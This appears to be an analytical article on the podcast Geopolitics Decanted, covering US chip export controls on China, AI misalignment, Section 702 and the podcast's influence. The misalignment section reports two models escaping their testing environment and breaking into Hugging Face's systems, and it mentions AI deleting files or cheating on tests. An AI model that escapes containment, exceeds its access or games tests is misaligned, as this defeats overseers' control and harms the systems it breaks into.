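There are still ways round the limit. It applies to one data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese company might spread its work over unconnected sites. This would work much better for answering queries than for training, which needs thousands of chips to work together. *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (Dent, 2026) raises concerns about the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are buying large numbers of American chips while keeping close ties with China. Data centres there would have to establish who really owns each customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, may not be leading the effort. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule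 Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Recent reports suggest the new restrictions could still hurt Chinese companies. Parekh cites a headline in The Information, a technology news site, saying they face a "dire future" as the United States tightens access to its chips and models. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

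The controls have clearly restricted China's hardware but have had a modest effect on its models, mainly because Chinese companies could rent American chips and copy from American models. The new rule will be a better test if Washington enforces it. If the gap grows in 2027, that would suggest those companies had depended on the loopholes. If it stays at six to eight months, the critics will have a much stronger case.

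### From "Terminator AIs" to misalignment

The podcast's other two AI episodes covered what the technology can do and what might go wrong with it. In October 2023 Gilbert Herrera, research director of the National Security Agency, explained why quantum computers would have few uses beyond breaking certain codes, and why AI would change daily life sooner. He and Alperovitch also discussed the need for a theory of why AI models make errors and invent facts.

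Buchanan's White House interview that December covered President Biden's executive order on AI, developers' duty to report on their most advanced models, and how the United States could keep its lead. In the show notes, Silverado dismisses the idea that "Terminator AIs" will kill us, but warns that "evil people using AI just might". The notes for the November 2026 episode, by contrast, list "the risks of misalignment and misuse" alongside cyber warfare and biological threats. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

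A change in the show notes is not evidence that Alperovitch or Buchanan changed his mind. The two descriptions are also compatible, because a misaligned system might delete a company's files or cheat on a test without trying to kill anyone. A person could have dismissed the killer AI of films in 2023 while taking these more ordinary dangers seriously.

Events had also made misalignment harder to leave out. In July 2026 Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, opened an episode of his own podcast with the news that two OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, he adds that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened.

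### Would a longer lead make AI safer?

According to the notes for the 2026 episode, even a lead of six to nine months in frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, could have "enormous strategic consequences". Computer security is one example. McGuire warns that users can easily strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and that such models may soon be able to hack companies on their own. If Chinese developers release such a model six to eight months after an American company has built its equivalent, defenders have that long to find and repair the flaws it could exploit. This doesn't require anyone to slow down, but defenders need access to the American model and must act on what it finds. Buchanan is only cautiously optimistic that they will. He thinks AI could eventually favour defence, after a difficult transition, but complains that too few organisations follow even basic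 security practices.

A more ambitious argument is that a lead gives American developers time to make a dangerous model safe before China catches up. Buchanan comes close to this argument when he tells Schneider that an advantage in computing power "buys us time", and that the United States gets no credit for time it wastes. But in that interview he mainly wants to use the time to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He compares AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented and Germany later used to overrun much of Europe. Rapid military adoption and careful safety work compete for the same few months. If a model might be misaligned, putting it quickly into military systems also makes a failure more dangerous.

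McGuire counts three American developers at the frontier, so the American lead doesn't belong to any single company. If one of them paused for six months to fix a problem, it would probably fall behind the other two long before a Chinese company overtook it. The companies can use the national lead to be more cautious only if the government requires all of them to slow down or they agree to do so together.

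In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a former executive at the electronics company HTC, rejects the argument that the United States must develop AI as fast as possible because China would keep going if America slowed down. He calls this a serious misunderstanding. If he is right, racing creates a danger that both countries could avoid, but if he is wrong, an American pause would give away the lead that was supposed to make the pause possible. The two sides would need a way to check each other's conduct, and export controls may make Beijing less willing to accept one, since it has reason to see American talk of safety as another attempt to hold China back.

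The Hugging Face break-in gives Graylin's side some support. The models that escaped were American, and an American lead over China did not prevent it. The Chinese model was useful to the victim. But a company using a Chinese product is very different from two governments agreeing to limit their most valuable technology.

Supporters of the race accept that it involves trade-offs. The publisher of *The Bitter Struggle* describes a conflict within democracies in which every choice sets "speed against caution". Mallaby sees a similar conflict in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, which discusses how Washington can encourage enough innovation to stay ahead of China, prevent a catastrophe and reassure an anxious public. He argues that the piecemeal measures on offer are not enough.

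Distillation weakens the case for speed because each stronger model an American company releases gives Chinese developers a better one to copy, so faster American progress also speeds up China's. Restricting chips and blocking distillation could widen the American lead without American companies moving any faster. Export controls are therefore easier to reconcile with caution than a race is, provided that Washington lets developers use some of the extra time for safety.

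## Guests, audience and influence in Washington

Officials agree to appear on *Geopolitics Decanted*, and Buchanan and Collins used the podcast to discuss chip controls that they had helped create. There is little public evidence about the size of its audience, and none that an episode has changed a government decision. Alperovitch has had more direct ways to influence policy, some of which predate the podcast.

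### Serving and former officials

Alperovitch has interviewed four serving officials, all within 16 weeks in 2023. On 21 August he and Gray released an interview with Illia Vitiuk, head of the cyber department of Ukraine's security service, about how Russian intelligence attacks Ukrainian networks and how his service responds. Interviews followed with Bryan Vorndran, who ran the FBI's Cyber Division, on 7 September; Herrera of the NSA on 18 October; and Buchanan on 8 December. Judging by the show notes, no guest since then has been a serving official.

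Former officials appear more often. In March 2022 Chris Krebs, who had led the American agency that protects civilian networks, discussed possible Russian cyberattacks on the West. Later guests included Wolf, Kanapathy and Vipin Narang, who had worked at the Pentagon on plans for using nuclear weapons. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who had sailed through the Strait of Hormuz more than 25 times, explained how to reopen it.

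Such experience can also give a guest a stake in the subject. Amos Yadlin, a retired Israeli general, came on in June 2025 to discuss Israel's attack on Iran's nuclear programme. According to the show notes on Play Podcasts, he had helped to plan the operation for almost 20 years. That made him well informed about the attack but not a neutral judge of whether it was wise.

At least one guest later returned to government. Kanapathy became the National Security Council's senior director for Asia in 2025, about a year after his second appearance. He had previously been the council's director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and that experience is a much likelier reason for his appointment than the podcast. Collins may have returned too. Silverado introduced him in May 2023 as a former assistant director for technology strategy at the White House and in 2026 as a former director of technology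 at the National Security Council, but he could have held both posts before his first appearance.

Other podcasts interview the same people. GZERO Media's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer* lists a 14 November 2026 episode in which Buchanan discusses the race to control AI. He returned to *Geopolitics Decanted* just over a week later. He has also discussed AI competition with China on a CSIS podcast, *Is AI a Game Changer in U.S.-China Competition?* Authors with a new book usually accept many invitations, so his return is weak evidence of the standing of *Geopolitics Decanted*.

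### The FBI's case for Section 702

Vorndran's interview is a useful test of the podcast's effect on policy because Congress soon had to vote on its subject, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Instead, a special court approved the government's general procedures for up to a year at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and critics want the government to get a warrant before it searches the collected data for information about Americans.

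The title of Silverado Policy Accelerator's episode, *Why 702 is America's most valuable intelligence program*, makes its position clear. Vorndran's examples included a foreign country's plots to assassinate American officials, which the programme helped to disrupt. It also helped the FBI identify the hackers behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier, and recover the ransom. He also discussed the FBI's failures to follow the programme's rules, but the podcast has not devoted an episode to the case for requiring a warrant.

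The government had been making Vorndran's argument for months. In a speech on 28 February 2023, Matthew Olsen of the Justice Department warned that the government had no adequate substitute for Section 702, and he particularly stressed the threat from China (Brookings, 2023). The attorney general and the director of national intelligence had written to Congress that morning to urge renewal.

In April 2024, Congress renewed the law for two years. The proposal to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The Record reported that the Biden administration had vigorously opposed it. The Senate also rejected a warrant requirement and passed the renewal 60–34, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law.

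Vorndran's side won, but that is poor evidence that his interview helped. The House vote was so close that influencing a single member could have mattered, but nothing connects any member's vote to the podcast, and the administration was itself lobbying against the amendment.

On 11 June 2026 the House rejected a three-week extension of the law by 218 votes to 198. Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026) reports that most Democrats opposed the extension because President Trump had made Bill Pulte acting director of national intelligence, while some conservatives wanted reforms. The law lapsed the next day. Members of both parties considered it one of the government's most important intelligence tools, and many of those who let it lapse already agreed with Vorndran that the programme was valuable.

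Surveillance under the programme continued because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees were trying in November to renew the law before the new Congress. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants major reforms first, thought he was closer than ever to winning them.

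### The host and his think tank

Alperovitch testified on cybersecurity to the House Homeland Security Committee in February 2021, a year before the podcast's first episode. He had also begun advising the Pentagon on cybersecurity strategy by July 2022, though his published biographies give no dates for that work.

Alperovitch was a founding member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security created in February 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend changes to government and industry. Its first report, published that July, examined a serious security flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. He and the board's deputy chair discussed the report with Patja, Wittes and colleagues (2022) in *Adkins and Alperovitch Talk About the Cyber Safety Review Board and Log4j*, an episode of Lawfare's podcast. That month's episodes of *Geopolitics Decanted*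 covered rocket launchers, fighter jets and Russian gas. The board's recommendations gave him a way to influence policy independent of his own podcast.

He also served on the Homeland Security Advisory Council, which advises the head of the department. The Milken Institute's undated biography, *Dmitri Alperovitch*, still lists both positions as current, but the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025.

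Silverado's research may also influence policy, and the podcast has sometimes publicised it. The January 2023 episode on Russian imports presented a report that used trade data to work out how Russia was getting round sanctions. Silverado found that Russia had built up large stocks before the war and was now getting goods through China and former Soviet republics. In the episode, Silverado's researchers recommended ways for American officials to tighten the rules.

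Apart from Alperovitch, Silverado's staff have appeared as guests or interviewers in only four of the 82 episodes. Silverado has since published research on computer servers and Chinese rare-earth exports. Its report *The End to End Spectrum of AI Dominance* (2025) compares American and Chinese data centres, energy and supply chains. None of these reports has had its own episode, so the podcast would deserve little credit if an official acted on one of them.

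### Audience and citations

The public figures for the podcast's audience are ratings, not listener counts. In January 2026 it averaged 4.8 out of 5 from 529 ratings on Apple Podcasts and Spotify, according to the Podnews directory page *Geopolitics Decanted with Dmitri Alperovitch*. Rephonic, which supplies those figures, had counted 531 by April. Podbean, which hosts the podcast, measures downloads for Silverado, but neither publishes a total. Rephonic sells its own estimates of listener numbers to subscribers.

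A high rating shows that the people who chose to rate a podcast liked it, but not how many others listened or whether any of them work in government. Listeners also rate podcasts for reasons unrelated to policy. One gave *Geopolitics Decanted* five stars for using the *Blade Runner* theme and admitted they hadn't heard the episode. Another liked the programme but took off two stars because Alperovitch interrupts his guests.

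Even a large audience wouldn't show that the podcast influences policy, because ten listeners who draft sanctions could matter more than 100,000 who don't. Download figures wouldn't distinguish between the two groups.

Rephonic lists five podcasts with a similar audience: *War on the Rocks*, *Net Assessment*, *School of War*, *Ukraine: The Latest* and *In Moscow's Shadows*, whose host, Mark Galeotti, appeared on *Geopolitics Decanted* in December 2022. All five are about war, strategy or Russia, and none specialises in China or technology. The list is only a rough guide to listeners' interests, but it suggests that the podcast still mainly attracts people interested in the subject it started with.

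There is also no clear example of a congressional hearing, government report or major newspaper using an episode as a source. That is weak evidence that nobody in Washington listens, since a staff member can learn from an interview without citing it. Anyone who wants to cite Alperovitch also has material that is easier to cite, such as his book or the New York Times article in which he and Radchenko set out the prospects for a peace deal before the January 2025 episode on North Korea.

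### The range of opinion

The podcast's guests disagree more about weapons and military strategy than about the aims of American policy. Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, and Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, both wanted Ukraine to have Western jets but disagreed about which ones. In July 2022 Bagwell said the F-16 was one of the best fighter jets to give Ukraine. The following April Bronk called it a terrible fit for Ukrainian airfields and recommended the Swedish Gripen. When the first F-16s arrived in 2024, Bronk returned to explain why they would not transform the war.

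Bronk also challenged earlier episodes' enthusiasm for small drones. Andrey Liscovich, whose charity supplies equipment to Ukrainian forces, had described several times how cheap drones were changing the war. In August 2025 Bronk argued that NATO should not make small drones its main source of firepower, though he still supported investing in them.

Alperovitch also argues with his guests. In April 2024, he and the New York Times writer Bill Hennigan debated whether to limit the president's power to launch a nuclear first strike. He and Narang debated whether the United States should aim its nuclear weapons at an enemy's forces or its cities. On the first anniversary of the invasion of Ukraine, he and Kofman discussed what they had got wrong.

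Two episodes on North Korea appear to contradict each other. "Why North Korea is Probably Not Planning a War", from February 2024, features Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear weapons. "Why North Korea Is Planning a Second Korean War and How to Stop It", from January 2025, features Radchenko and Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea.

The titles contrast more sharply than the published descriptions. Most of the topics listed for the Lewis episode concern American missiles and the spread of nuclear weapons, while the later episode covers the chances of both a war and a peace deal. North Korea also sent soldiers to fight for Russia in the 11 months between the episodes, so new events may explain part of the difference. Alperovitch published both conclusions, but Lewis and Lankov never debated each other.

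The range is narrower on chip controls. No episode features a guest known mainly for opposing them, and no Chinese official or scholar from a mainland university has appeared to explain how Beijing sees them. Alperovitch debated with Buchanan and Collins whether the controls had worked, but all three want the United States to stay ahead. A critic might ask whether the controls are worth their cost to American companies, or whether the race with China is itself a mistake.

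Another podcast shows that an interviewer can test the policy without finding a new guest. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Mallaby discusses the limits of export controls with McGuire, who helped create them. The Council has also interviewed Graylin, who rejects the race altogether.

The closest comparison on this subject is ChinaTalk, which covers chips and AI far more often. Its host recorded an interview with Wolf about the chip rules on 9 October 2022, six days before Alperovitch's episode with him came out. In *New Tech Export Controls with Kevin Wolf*, published by Lawfare, Schneider (2022) introduced the interview by asking whether the rules would stop China from making more advanced chips, whether that goal was worth pursuing, whether officials could enforce them, and what the United States would lose by acting alone.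 ChinaTalk presented the policy as much more open to question than Silverado did in its admiring show notes.

ChinaTalk also has closer ties to the people who made the policy. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that most of the White House group behind the controls had been on the programme, and its guests include Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The circle is small, and in 2022 Schneider worked for Rhodium Group, the firm of Logan Wright, who was later a guest of Alperovitch's.

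Even these ties don't show that ChinaTalk changed the policy. Buchanan says he was already convinced that computing power was important when he and his colleagues began work on the controls in 2021. *Geopolitics Decanted* has a much weaker claim to have influenced the rules, since it released its first episode on chips after the government had acted.
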